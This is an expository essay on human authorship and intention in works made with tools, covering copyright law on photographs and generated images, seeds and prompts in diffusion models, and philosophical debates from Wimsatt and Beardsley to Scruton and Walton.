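# Human authorship, expression and intention in works made with tools, assistants and machines

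## What authorship, expression and intention mean in law and in art theory

The author of a work is the person whom others credit as its maker. In law the author is normally also the first owner of the copyright, unless an employer is, so disputes about authorship are often about money and permission. Critics and philosophers want to know whose work they are looking at, and whether the maker's plans should guide how they read it. The authorship of most works is clear, but it becomes harder to settle when something stands between a person and the finished work, such as a camera, a team of hired sculptors or a computer. The newest case is the generative model, a program trained on many examples that produces new text, images or sound when a user types an instruction, called a prompt.

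Questions about authorship, expression and intention arise even with a much older tool, the paintbrush. A painter decides to paint three pears on a blue cloth. She mixes the colours and makes every stroke herself. Halfway through, she finds the shadow under the middle pear too heavy, scrapes it off and repaints it. She did not plan the fine ridges that the bristles leave in the paint, or the pale streak that a loose hair drags across the cloth, but she likes the streak and leaves it.

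The painter conceived this picture, meaning that she formed the mental plan. She also settled its details, turning the plan into a definite thing on canvas, which lawyers call execution. She could foresee the result and correct it, and she chose to keep it, including the parts that nobody planned. Her control, meaning the degree to which she determined the details, was high but not complete. The ridges came from the bristles, but she knew roughly what bristles do, and nobody proposes the brush as a co-author. The streak became hers by adoption, meaning that she accepted a result she had not planned.

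When someone uses a camera or hires a sculptor, the answers to the four questions can be different people, or nobody. Ginsburg and Budiardjo (2019), two American legal scholars, discuss machine cases in *Authors and Machines*. They look for authors only among the people who build or use the machine, and count someone as an author if that person was sufficiently involved in both conception and execution. Sometimes neither the designer nor the user meets this test, and they call the work "authorless". Correcting and keeping need separate questions because a person can do either without doing much of the planning or making.

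### What copyright protects

Copyright gives its owner exclusive rights over a work for a limited time, above all the right to copy it. In the United States and the European Union, that time is generally the author's life plus seventy years. Copyright does not cover ideas, so anyone may paint three pears on a blue cloth, but they need permission to copy the pears and the light as another painter painted them. Lawyers call that particular form the work's expression.

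The line between idea and expression is a problem for claims to authorship that rest on a plan. Guan (2026), in *Reconstructing Originality in Human*, objects that accounts based on the author's vision, including Ginsburg and Budiardjo's, risk crossing that line when nobody can show a link between the vision and the form fixed in the work. These accounts also require execution, so the objection applies only where the execution is vague, which is where claims to authorship of machine-made works tend to be weakest.

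Expression must also be original. The American standard comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute over telephone directories. Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, published a directory with about 7,700 listings. Feist wanted them for a larger regional directory, failed to get a licence and used them anyway. Of Feist's 46,878 listings, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious names that Rural had planted to detect copying. The Court ruled for Feist anyway. It held that a work is original if its author created it independently and it shows at least a minimal degree of creativity. The work need not be novel. If two poets, each unaware of the other, write identical poems, both poems are original. Rural's listings were not original because Rural had only gathered existing facts and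 put them in alphabetical order.

Rural had worked to compile its listings, and some lower courts had treated such work as enough for copyright. Under their "sweat of the brow" doctrine, a man who walked the streets of a town noting names and occupations became the author of what he collected. The US Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, saying that copyright "rewards originality, not effort". A copyist who spends a year reproducing someone else's canvas has worked harder than most painters but has originated nothing. The justices added that copyright in a compilation is thin. It covers only the compiler's own selection and arrangement, not the underlying material, so a person can own part of what is on a page and have no claim to the rest.

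European judges use a different test, under which a work is original if it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to a portrait photograph in its *Painer* ruling of 2011, and to dining tables and a modular furniture system in December 2025. In the furniture cases, the court excluded choices dictated by technical constraints and free choices that left no personal imprint on the object (*Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements*, 2025). Judges may not presume that a free choice was creative and must find the creative choices in the object's shape, according to a summary of the ruling by the case-law site IPPT, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025). The maker's intentions may help as evidence, but they are neither necessary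 nor decisive, because intentions are ideas and copyright protects them only as far as the author has expressed them in the work.

### Two senses of "expression" and three kinds of intention

Philosophers of art use "expression" differently, to mean making a thought or feeling clear in a medium so that others can find it in the work. A work can have expression in the legal sense with little or none in the artistic sense, or the reverse. A carefully chosen list of restaurants, with no commentary, contains legal expression in its selection and order but need not convey any feeling. A single howl of grief conveys a great deal of feeling, yet there is almost nothing in it that copyright can protect.

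Theories of artistic expression disagree about how much the handling of the material matters. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the literary critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley compare two of them. On their reading, Benedetto Croce held that the private intuition is the art and that the public medium is not a subject for aesthetics. Curt Ducasse described art as the conscious objectification of feelings, which includes a critical moment when the artist looks at what she has made and corrects it if it is inadequate. The painter who scrapes off the shadow she painted fits Ducasse's theory well, and also that of R. G. Collingwood, who held that an artist discovers her feeling in the act of expressing it. Wimsatt and Beardsley complained that Ducasse never says by what standard the artist finds her first attempt inadequate.

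"Intention" covers at least three things. A person may intend to make a work of a certain kind, which the philosopher Jerrold Levinson calls a categorial intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Art and Interpretation* gives the example of a text that could be a grocery list or an experimental story. If it is read as a list, it conveys nothing beyond the groceries. A person may also intend the work to have certain features, such as a patch of crimson in the lower right corner. And a person may intend to mean something by the work, which Levinson calls a semantic intention.

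People often fail to give works the features they intend. The philosopher Sherri Irvin (2005) argues in *The Artist's Sanction in Contemporary Art* that artists fix a work's features through what they publicly do and present, never through intention alone. If a painter wants a metallic surface but does not achieve one, the surface is not metallic, even if her diaries prove that she wanted it to be.

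Irvin's main example is *Time and Mrs. Tiber* (1976), a shelf of decaying preserves by the Canadian artist Liz Magor. Magor found some of the jars in an abandoned house, added others she had made herself, and let them decay. She reportedly told conservators at the National Gallery of Canada to throw the work in the garbage once they could no longer exhibit it, but later agreed that the gallery should move it to a study collection instead. Irvin holds that Magor's decision changed the work, whereas the same decision by a curator acting alone would have changed only what happened to the jars. Magor had not made many of the objects, but she had the authority to decide which of their changes belonged to the work. Viewers have to take the decay into account, but her authority does not extend to what it means, and they can disagree with her about that.

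### The intentional fallacy and the death of the author

The two best-known attacks on the author are about the meaning and value of works. In one, Wimsatt and Beardsley held that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging whether a literary work succeeds. They argued that if a poet did what he set out to do, the critic can see this in the poem and doesn't need the poet's letters, and that if he failed, the letters are evidence of an intention he didn't carry out in the poem.

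Wimsatt and Beardsley tried the argument on a stanza by John Donne, which contrasts the "moving of th'earth" with a trembling of the heavenly spheres. A critic had read the first phrase as an allusion to the new astronomy, in which the earth circles the sun, and had good biographical evidence that Donne followed Kepler and Galileo. Wimsatt and Beardsley replied that the words describe an earthquake, because the movement brings "harmes and feares" and people reckon up afterwards what it did, which they could not do with a smooth and endless orbit. Whichever reading is better, both sides assume that Donne wrote the stanza. The essay even grants that a poem does not come about by accident and has a designing intellect as its cause. When Wimsatt and Beardsley said that the poem belongs to the public, they were not disputing ordinary copyright but denying the poet what Patterson (1990), in *Intention*,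 describes as ownership of its meaning, "a kind of intellectual copyright".

Their position has had serious opponents, including E. D. Hirsch, who pointed to Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*. Many readers took it for a sincere attack on religious dissenters, and only Defoe's intention seems to make it ironic. Beardsley answered that an ironic text must at least give readers a chance to notice the irony. Philosophers still disagree about whether intention settles what a text means, but all sides agree that Defoe is the pamphlet's author.

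Roland Barthes's *The Death of the Author* is harder to read as a claim only about meaning. Barthes takes a sentence about a woman's fears and whims from a story by Balzac, asks whether the speaker is the hero, Balzac the man or universal wisdom, and answers that nobody can ever know. He argues that giving a text an Author closes it by fixing a final meaning, whereas a text is a tissue of quotations from the whole culture and its unity lies in the reader. This much is a theory of reading. But Barthes also says that a writer can only combine existing kinds of writing and never originate one, which sounds like a denial that anyone is the author of anything.

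Barthes's "The Death of the Author" would not remove the author in law. Barthes keeps a person who writes, the "scriptor", who comes into being together with the text. A scriptor who combines old material independently and with a little creativity meets the originality standard in *Feist*. Anyone who cites Barthes to show that a picture has no maker, or that whoever likes it may claim it, needs a further argument.

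Intention may still matter to whether a work exists at all. Irvin (2006), in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, notes that the letters "chair" mean a seat in English and flesh in French, so a string of characters alone is not a literary work. One could hold that intention helps make the string the work it is while denying that it fixes the work's meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of marks on sand that look like a poem. According to the entry, we would plausibly stop calling them a poem if we learned that they had formed by accident. Some intentional act is therefore probably necessary, but the example does not show how many of the details the person must have intended.

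In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) asks why artists who copy other people's images count as authors and forgers do not. She answers that artists bear ultimate responsibility for whatever objectives they pursue through the work, while a forger's central objectives are already set by the activity of forging. Artists can bear this responsibility without having made the details themselves.

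### How a prompt and a seed become a picture

With an image model the details come from a process that the user starts and mostly does not see. The leading method by 2025, according to *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), was diffusion. Engineers take a very large number of captioned pictures, add random noise to them, and adjust a network until it can estimate the noise, given the caption. The network can then start from noise alone and work towards a picture that never existed:

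1. Software converts the prompt into numbers that the network can use.
2. The seed, an ordinary whole number, goes into a random-number generator, which fills a grid with noise. Each value is an independent draw from a bell curve. The same seed gives the same grid again.
3. The network estimates how much of the grid is noise, with the prompt as its guide, and the program removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds of this, shapes have formed.
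4. In the common "latent" version, the grid is a compressed image, and a decoder expands it to full size.

*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains that one can get five different pictures of tulips by keeping the same prompt and generating five grids of noise. The network turns the accidental patterns in each grid into different flowers. A few grids lead to a faithful picture even when the program applies the prompt weakly, while others produce pictures that stray from the prompt even under strong guidance.

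*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) measured how much the seed affects a generated image. The researchers ran 22,512 prompts with 1,024 seeds each on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million images. They then trained a classifier to identify the seed from an image. It was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Some seeds tended to produce grey or bordered pictures whatever the prompt. Location, size and depth also depended largely on the seed. When the researchers varied the adjectives in a prompt for a horse, the horse stayed in roughly the same place. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same effect across subjects, reporting that a lion and a cat made from one seed often share a pose and layout.

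Both models in the 46-million-image test are old, and the seed may matter less in some later ones. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tested FLUX-dev and Janus-Pro with five seeds and found that randomness might alter the layout but had little effect on whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* describes a marked lack of variety in models built for high fidelity and treats it as a problem. These findings are broadly consistent, because the prompt mostly determines what is in the picture, while the seed strongly affects where things are placed and how they look.

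A user who types "three pears on a blue cloth" has conceived the subject, but she has not decided which pear leans or how close it sits to the edge, and she cannot foresee either before the first picture appears. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control for authorship, at least with the technology generally available at the time. Trying another seed is more like rolling dice again than repainting a shadow. Keeping the seed and changing one word is closer to correction, because much of the layout tends to stay the same, though the new word may also move things she wanted to leave alone.

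## Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde and the authorship of camera images

A camera also puts details into a picture that its user never drew. In the 1880s American judges had to decide whether such a picture could still have an author, and both sides in the dispute over image models still cite the case.

In January 1882, while touring the United States, Oscar Wilde sat for Napoleon Sarony, a celebrity photographer in New York. Sarony's studio filled a building on Union Square, and his props included an Egyptian mummy and a crocodile, according to the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004). In the picture *Oscar Wilde, No. 18*, Wilde sits on a settee strewn with tapestries and fur. He wears a velvet suit and silk stockings, rests his head on one hand and holds a small book in the other.

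The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied the portrait and put 85,000 copies on the market. *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony (US 1884)* (Ginsburg, 2020) reproduces one surviving version, an advertising card with the compliments of Ehrich Bros., a New York store. Sarony sued and won $610.

Burrow-Giles argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs. The US Constitution lets Congress give exclusive rights to "authors" for their "writings", and Congress had added photographs to the list of protected works in 1865. The company said that a photograph was not a writing and a photographer was not an author. The trial judge avoided the question in the Circuit Court, S.D. New York's *Sarony v. Borrow-Giles Lithographic Co* (1883). He said that a court should strike down an Act of Congress only when it has no reasonable doubt that the Act is invalid, and he had some doubt in this case. The company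 took the case to the Supreme Court.

### The objection that a camera only records

Burrow-Giles contrasted photographs with paintings and engravings. The company said that a painting embodies its author's conception, whereas a photographer transfers the outlines of an existing object to a plate, and the result's highest merit is its accuracy. It acknowledged real invention in the chemistry and the equipment, but said this was a matter for patents. It argued that the rest was manual operation, with no place for originality. The philosopher Roger Scruton later made a related argument, that photographs do not express thought.

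In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), Justice Samuel Miller used history to interpret the Constitution's word "writings". Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and prints in 1802, when many of the Constitution's framers were still active, so Miller reasoned that the word could not mean only words on paper. The early statutes left out photographs because photography did not yet exist. He defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and took writings to include every form in which an author gives visible expression to the ideas in his mind.

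This showed that a photograph could have an author. To show that Sarony's did, Miller relied on the trial court's finding that Sarony had made the picture "entirely from his own original mental conception". He had given it visible form by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume, draperies and accessories, arranging the light and shade, and "suggesting and evoking the desired expression". The justices held that these findings made the picture an original work of art and Sarony its author. This list has mattered more in later cases than the dictionary definition, because each item connects one of Sarony's decisions to something a viewer can see in the print.

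Miller wrote that the company's objection might be true of the ordinary production of a photograph, and that "on the question as thus stated we decide nothing". He also insisted that a photographer who sued prove the picture was original, because nobody had checked this earlier. An official examined an inventor's claim before granting a patent, but a photographer in 1884 secured copyright by depositing two copies with the Librarian of Congress.

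French lawyers had already examined the moment of exposure more closely than Miller did. A note printed with the Circuit Court's decision includes a translation of their debate, taken from a treatise by Eugène Pouillet. An imperial advocate named Thomas granted that a photographer may do intellectual work in choosing and arranging a subject, but argued that all of it comes before the picture takes shape. He said that a painter keeps correcting until the last moment, whereas a photographer who has set up the apparatus is from then on "a complete stranger to what is taking place", because light makes the picture.

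Pouillet replied by imagining a painter who could put his picture on the canvas in one stroke, just as he had conceived it. Nobody would deny that the picture was a product of his mind, he argued, so the speed and ease of the execution cannot matter. He added that two photographers with the same model will produce distinguishable pictures. Some French judges took a middle course and asked whether each photograph was artistic enough, which Pouillet thought would turn the courts into academies.

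Thomas's speech would fit easily into a legal brief today if "light" were replaced with "a diffusion model". Pouillet's reply is harder to reuse because it describes a painter whose picture comes out just as he conceived it, which usually doesn't happen for a person who types a prompt.

### The cricketers and the firm that wanted their picture

Miller found support in the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Nottage v Jackson* (1883). The owners of the London Stereoscopic Company had sent an employee to photograph the touring Australian cricket team. The New Zealand Herald's *Important Question of Copy Right* (1883) places the team at the Oval in London, but Miller wrote that the employee went to "some country town". The owners registered the photograph with themselves as its authors and sued a photographer named Jackson for copying it.

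The Fine Arts Copyright Act, 1862, had already given photographs copyright for the author's life plus seven years. The judges had to decide who the author was, and they chose the employee. The owners lost because they had registered the wrong people. In the passages that the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, Brett, the senior judge, treated the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who supervised the arrangement and put the people in position. Lord Justice Cotton thought an author is the person who makes the thing as its "inventive or mastermind".

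The ruling caused brief alarm in Parliament. Hansard for 6 August 1883 records that a member named Macfarlane asked whether it would permit "wholesale piracy" and whether it invalidated the copyright in every photograph taken so far. The Attorney General said that he had seen only a newspaper report. Later statutes dealt with the problem by giving employers the copyright in most of what their staff produce. That rule concerns ownership and does not affect the judges' point about authorship. The owners had wanted and paid for a picture of the Australian team, but somebody else had decided how it would look.

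The employee seems to have both arranged the players and taken the negative, so the English judges did not need to say which act made him the author. In Sarony's studio, one man did the arranging and another took the negative.

### The man who worked Sarony's camera

Sarony did not operate the camera. Farley reports that his regular cameraman, Benjamin Richardson, had worked with him for years, and that there is no evidence that Sarony directed Richardson's technical choices. She also doubts that Sarony invented the pose. Wilde built his public image carefully, and the head resting on the hand was his trademark look.

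The justices heard none of this. The parties had waived a jury and argued only questions of law, and nobody else claimed to be the author. Farley points out that the wording of the crucial finding also appears in Sarony's brief. When Miller wrote that Sarony alone had made the arrangement, he was in effect accepting Sarony's description of his work.

This history has come up again in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, where Jason Allen claims copyright in a picture he made with 624 prompts and cites Farley's article in support. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the article is irrelevant because the Court did not consider what any assistants had contributed. It describes Farley as claiming that assistants both staged the scene and worked the camera. But Farley credits the staging to Sarony, who cajoled and even intimidated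 his sitters to get the expressions he wanted.

The government's answer is right about precedent. The justices never heard of Richardson, so they cannot have ruled that Sarony was free to leave the camera to him. The history still helps Allen a little, since Sarony, the model author in this area of law, probably never touched the camera. But the U.S. Copyright Office already agrees with Allen that using a machine does not rule out authorship and that an author need not physically make the work. And the velvet, fur and light were in place by the time Richardson exposed the plate. How much an author may leave to other people became a harder question in later disputes over sculptors and their assistants.

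Farley focuses more on what the Court left out. Sarony registered eleven of the twenty-seven photographs he took of Wilde that day, and he was a skilled retoucher, but Miller mentions neither the selection nor the retouching. Farley argues that confining authorship to the preparations let judges keep treating photographs as trustworthy evidence, because everything after the preparations could still seem mechanical. This is an inference, since the opinion does not discuss evidence. Farley also suggests that Miller may have omitted the retouching simply because Sarony had not put it on his list.

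### From posed portraits to snapshots

For some years photographers won copyright cases by repeating that list. Benjamin Falk, a friend of Sarony's who often sued pirates, testified about how he had arranged curtains, lights and expressions. In one of his portraits, of a mother and child, the child had put her finger in her mouth without his direction. The judge in *Falk v. Brett Lithographing Co.* (1891) observed that Falk had done less than Sarony to prepare his subjects, but upheld the copyright. In 1897 Falk lost a case in which he had stated that he was the author but described no intellectual work.

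The list was little help when the photographer had posed nothing. *Pagano v. Charles Beseler Co.* (1916) was about a photograph of the New York Public Library, and the judge found originality in the photographer's choice of exactly when to take it. In 1921 Judge Learned Hand went much further, reading the Copyright Act of 1909 as protecting photographs regardless of how much "personality" had gone into them. On Farley's reading, Hand could not conceive of a photograph that lacked its author's imprint.

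Abraham Zapruder, a Dallas dressmaker with a home movie camera, filmed the assassination of President Kennedy. In *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968), the judge found enough creativity for copyright in his choice of camera, film, lens, place and time. Farley thinks this came close to absurdity, because the film was valuable as evidence and Zapruder had captured the shooting by chance. Her criticism is fair insofar as the judge treated luck as creative choice. But Time Inc. claimed copyright only in Zapruder's record of the event, and where he stood affected how that record looks.

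### Rendition, timing and the creation of the subject

In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), a federal judge in New York, Lewis Kaplan, put these scattered reasons in order. Jonathan Mannion had photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett from below, against a cloudy sky, in a plain white T-shirt and a great deal of jewellery. A design for a beer advertisement showed another man's torso in much the same style. Kaplan distinguished three ways in which a photograph can be original:

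- **Rendition** is how the photographer depicts the subject, through angle, light, exposure and similar choices.
- **Timing** is catching a particular moment.
- **Creation of the subject** is arranging the scene or people in front of the lens.

The source of a photograph's originality affects how far its copyright reaches. If the photographer's contribution is in rendition or timing, other people are free to photograph the same thing, but if he created the scene, they may infringe his copyright by restaging it.

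Mannion could not claim copyright in Garnett's face, torso or hands. But he had told Garnett to wear plain clothes and as much jewellery as possible, and to look "chilled out", and Kaplan counted these instructions towards the photograph's originality. The instructions closely resemble a prompt, except that Mannion could see what Garnett was wearing and how he was standing, and could have changed either before taking the picture. He also chose the angle and the lighting.

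A person can have a great deal of control and still make nothing original. Meshwerks, a digital modelling firm, measured Toyota's cars, built wire-frame computer models of them, and spent 80 to 100 hours correcting each one by hand. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that the models had no copyright. The firm's staff had used their skill to reproduce Toyota's designs exactly, and had added no setting, lighting or other feature of their own. Gorsuch read *Sarony* as protecting a photograph only to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about things like pose, background and light.

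He also wrote that in assessing originality judges look "only at the final product, not the process". The U.S. Copyright Office quotes this line against Allen, which seems awkward because it refused him over how he had made his picture. If only the product counted, a picture that won a state art competition should pass easily. However, under *Feist* the work must also come from the person who claims it. A judge can often see creativity in the picture itself, but nobody can tell from the print of *Oscar Wilde, No. 18* whether Sarony or Wilde thought of the pose.

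A photographer's copyright may cover little of what a photograph shows. In 2007 Donald Harney photographed a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a Boston church. The father was an impostor who called himself Clark Rockefeller, and the picture became famous after he abducted the girl the following year. Sony restaged it with actors for a television film. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), the appeals court ruled for Sony. Sony could copy the piggyback ride, the clothes and the things the pair were carrying because Harney had not arranged them. His own contribution was mainly the framing and light, and Sony had copied little of that. He would have had a much better case against someone who reprinted the photograph itself.

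European judges consider more stages of the work. The Austrian photographer Eva-Maria Painer had taken nursery-school portraits of Natascha Kampusch, who was kidnapped in 1998, and newspapers published them after Kampusch escaped in 2006. An Austrian court asked whether such portraits should have weaker protection because they leave the photographer so little creative freedom. In *Painer* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union said no. The court reasoned that a portrait photographer can make free and creative choices about the background, pose and lighting before taking the picture, about the framing, angle and atmosphere while taking it, and about the developing or use of software afterwards.

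That last group of choices, absent from *Sarony*, is more useful to people who edit generated pictures than to people who only pick one. The judges in *Painer* were describing how a photographer finishes a portrait she has already set up and taken, and they expected these choices to leave her "personal touch" on it.

### Whether writing a prompt is like posing a sitter

The photography cases support users of image models in some ways. A machine may do the drawing, and copyright requires very little creativity. Zapruder surely gave less thought to the look of his film than many people give to a prompt. Unplanned details don't defeat a claim either. Falk kept his copyright even though he hadn't planned for the child to put her finger in her mouth.

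Opponents answer that a photographer determines what the lens records, either by arranging it or by choosing where to point the camera. If Sarony moved Wilde's hand, its position in the picture changed too. A prompt, by contrast, describes a picture that does not exist yet, and a great many pictures could fit the description. The government's lawyers say that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts resembles posing a subject or choosing a costume. On this view, someone who only writes prompts is more like the owners in *Nottage*, who asked for a picture of the Australian team, than like Sarony.

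The comparison with the owners is strong when the user writes a short prompt and gets a single result, but it weakens as the user decides more of what appears in the picture. Someone who gives the software her own sketch and gets back a picture with every figure where she drew it has arranged a scene in a fairly ordinary sense.

Snapshots are a problem for the view that authorship requires detailed control. Suppose a tourist photographs a busy square with her phone. The software sets the focus, exposure and colour, and she hasn't arranged the scene or noticed half the people in it. In 1884 the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether a photograph like hers could be copyrighted, and as late as 1918 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in a dissent that photographs recording events without artistic skill had no copyright. American courts today would almost certainly call her the author. If she is, it seems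 odd to deny authorship to someone who revised a prompt for a week and rejected hundreds of results.

One answer is that the tourist's copyright is narrow. As with Harney's photograph, it covers the framing, the angle and perhaps the moment, but not the square or the people. This explains why the law can grant it so readily, but the prompter could reasonably ask for a narrow copyright too.

A better answer is that the tourist determined part of the picture, since the fountain is on the left because of where she stood. It may not even matter whether she was looking. A man who holds his phone above a crowd and shoots blind can hardly foresee the picture, but he still sets its viewpoint. The user of an image model may reply that she looks at the results afterwards and keeps one out of hundreds, much as Sarony kept eleven shots out of twenty-seven. But Sarony was choosing among pictures he had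 already staged, and Miller gave the choice no weight.

So the snapshot is a good argument against requiring control over most of the details, but it gives little support to the claim that a description is enough. A prompter who relies on it needs to name some feature of the picture that she fixed and that is more particular than the idea of three pears on a blue cloth. Some users could do this, but many could not. Photography has similar doubtful cases, such as pictures taken by surveillance cameras and satellites with nobody choosing the view or the moment. Farley thinks that if a human has to make those choices, such pictures would seem to have no copyright, however valuable they turned out to be.

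## Roger Scruton's argument that photographs do not express thought

The British philosopher Roger Scruton thought that a photograph does not express a thought, even when the photographer has chosen the view carefully. In *Photography and Representation*, Scruton (1981) argued that viewers can find a painter's thought about a subject in the painting itself, but cannot find a photographer's in the photograph. He concluded that photography is not a representational art. Philosophers have since applied parts of the debate to generated images.

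### The ideal photograph

Scruton compares an "ideal" painting with an "ideal" photograph. By ideal he does not mean best. An ideal photograph is one with nothing of painting mixed into it. It is a logical fiction that he uses to isolate what is special about photography, and he accepts that no actual photograph may fit the description. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The relation between a painting and its subject is intentional, meaning that it depends on what the painter had in mind. The subject need not exist, and a painting of a man may show no man in particular.
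2. The relation between an ideal photograph and its subject is causal. If it is a photograph of a man, a particular man was there, and he looked roughly like that at that moment.
3. In representational art, viewers take an interest in how the picture presents its subject, and they find in it a thought about the subject.
4. An ideal photograph only shows how its subject looked, so an interest in the photograph is really an interest in the subject.
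5. An ideal photograph is therefore not representational art.

In a painting of a man on horseback, the painter may give the rider authority through the eyes and reveal his arrogance through the position of an arm. Viewers see the rider as the painter saw him. For the same reason, a painting can have a different mood from its subject. Mantegna's *Crucifixion* is serene, whereas Scruton thinks a photograph of a martyrdom could only be horrifying.

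Scruton allows that a photograph can give signs of someone's character, but he distinguishes signs from expression. If a man stays silent when asked to defend his friend, other people may infer that the friend is guilty, but the man has not expressed that thought. On this view, a photographer who catches a revealing look has only given us something to draw conclusions from.

### Why staging and retouching do not count

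Scruton knew that photographers often arrange what they photograph. If a photographer drapes a nude model and calls the picture *Venus*, Scruton agrees that the photographer has represented Venus, but says that he did it with the model, before the exposure, and that the camera then recorded the result. The same argument would apply to Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The velvet and fur may express a thought about Wilde, but a visitor to the studio could have found the same thought by looking at the scene itself.

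The philosopher Richard Wollheim suggested a case without staging. A photographer comes across a drunken tramp, takes his picture and labels it *Silenus*, after the drunken companion of the god Dionysus. Scruton replied that pointing at the tramp and saying "Silenus" would have the same effect. In his view, the camera is used here to point at the tramp, as a finger could be, and a pointing finger is not a representation.

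A photographer cannot plan every freckle, wrinkle and speck of dust on a sleeve. He can paint them out after the exposure, but Scruton says he has then become a painter and the photograph is just a frame to paint around. Scruton treats photomontage the same way. If a photographer cuts Jane, Philip and Paul out of a photograph and rearranges them as a lovers' quarrel, the result represents a quarrel but is not a photograph of one.

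The photographer still chooses the viewpoint. To address this, Scruton imagines setting up an empty frame in a street so that, from a marked spot, it hides an ugly tower and centres a little lane between two classical façades. He would be acting with as much aesthetic care as most photographers do, yet he would see the street through the frame, not a representation of it.

This argument is hard to answer with examples, because Scruton counts anything a photographer does before the exposure as arranging the world and anything he does afterwards as painting. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the "New" Theory of Photography?*, objects that Scruton assumes that painting and photography have separate natures without showing that they do. Without that assumption, it is unclear why a photographer's retouching should count as painting rather than photography.

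### Walton's transparent pictures

Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, accepts that photographs depend causally on their subjects and draws the bolder conclusion that when we look at old family photographs "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". In setting out his view, *Photographs Are Not Transparent* explains that a photograph of your ancestor would have looked different if he or she had smiled instead of frowning. A painted portrait might also have looked different, but only if the painter noticed the smile, whereas the camera would have recorded it whatever the photographer believed. Vivian Mizrahi, in *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), extends the account to digital cameras, whose pixels also depend on light from the lens.

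Many philosophers think "see" is the wrong word. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll pointed out that someone who sees a coffee cup can tell where it is in relation to her own body, but she cannot do this with Abraham Lincoln in a photograph. Walton's *Looking Again through Photographs* recounts Edwin Martin's objection that footprints and seismograph tracings also have purely mechanical causes, yet nobody sees an earthquake by looking at a tracing. But Walton had always required more than a mechanical cause. People must also make the same kinds of mistakes with the picture as they make when they look at the thing itself. Someone looking at a photograph might confuse a house with a barn, while someone reading a description is more likely to confuse "house" with "horse" or "hearse".

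Scruton argued that because photographs are causally related to their subjects, they interest us only as substitutes for them. Walton denies that this follows. As Costello explains, Walton thinks that when we look at a photograph of an ancestor, we see her only by seeing the photograph's surface, which stays visible, unlike a clean window. We also imagine seeing her face to face, as we do with a painting. We can therefore take an interest in how the photograph shows her, which is an interest we could not have taken in the woman herself. Walton can explain both why we treat photographs as evidence and why we hang some of them in galleries.

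### What the photographer controls

Many photographers would say that they control things including the film, the exposure and the moment. Phillips (2009), in *Photography and Causation*, describes a picture of a moving train in which a long exposure has left a blur across the middle. A photographer who set a slow shutter speed to get that blur chose a feature of the picture that nobody watching the train could have seen. Scruton's comparison with a mirror fails here, and so does his premise that an interest in a photograph is always an interest in its subject.

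Costello accepts that camera settings can change a picture profoundly, but thinks defenders of photography concede too much if they stop there. They then accept Scruton's idea of the ideal photograph and argue only that real photographers depart from it, which makes photographs art in spite of being photographs. Costello also objects that Scruton treats causes and intentions as rivals, so that more of one means less of the other. Painting depends on causes too, since a painter's intention has to move a brush to produce a painting.

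In *Arrangement and Timing*, Cavedon-Taylor keeps the causal theory but sees a "Problem of the Missing Agent" in it, since it seems to leave the photographer nothing to do. He gives her a role by borrowing the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering an event and structuring the conditions for it. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ringing, while the electrician who wired it arranged for the button to ring the bell. A photographer can be a cause in either way while the light still forms the image.

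### When a photograph begins to exist

Phillips, who later published as Dawn Wilson, started what Costello calls the "new theory" of photography. She begins with the ordinary belief that a camera produces a photograph at the moment of exposure, and rejects it. Phillips separates three stages:

1. Light from the scene forms a "light image" on the film or sensor, which changes as the scene changes.
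2. The film or sensor records this light image. She calls the recording the "photographic event", and no photograph exists yet.
3. A person or a machine processes the record into something visible, and this is the photograph.

A person standing inside a camera obscura, a dark room with a small hole or lens in one wall, can see a light image. If the room faces an open book, the person can read the page on the opposite wall, and the image changes when someone turns the page. Scruton's mirror and empty frame behave the same way. Phillips concludes that Scruton's ideal photograph is a light image and that he never described a photograph.

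Phillips also denies that the causal relation gives a photograph its subject. One of her examples shows a toy horse on a wall, with a church, a road and a lamp post. All of these helped cause the picture, so causation alone cannot determine which of them is its subject. The tide causes a line of debris on a beach, but the line is not a picture of the tide. She argues that if a photograph has a subject, somebody's intention must have helped determine it. The things in front of the lens are part of the photographer's materials, much as paint is part of a painter's. She claims to have answered Scruton's argument, not to have shown that photographs are art.

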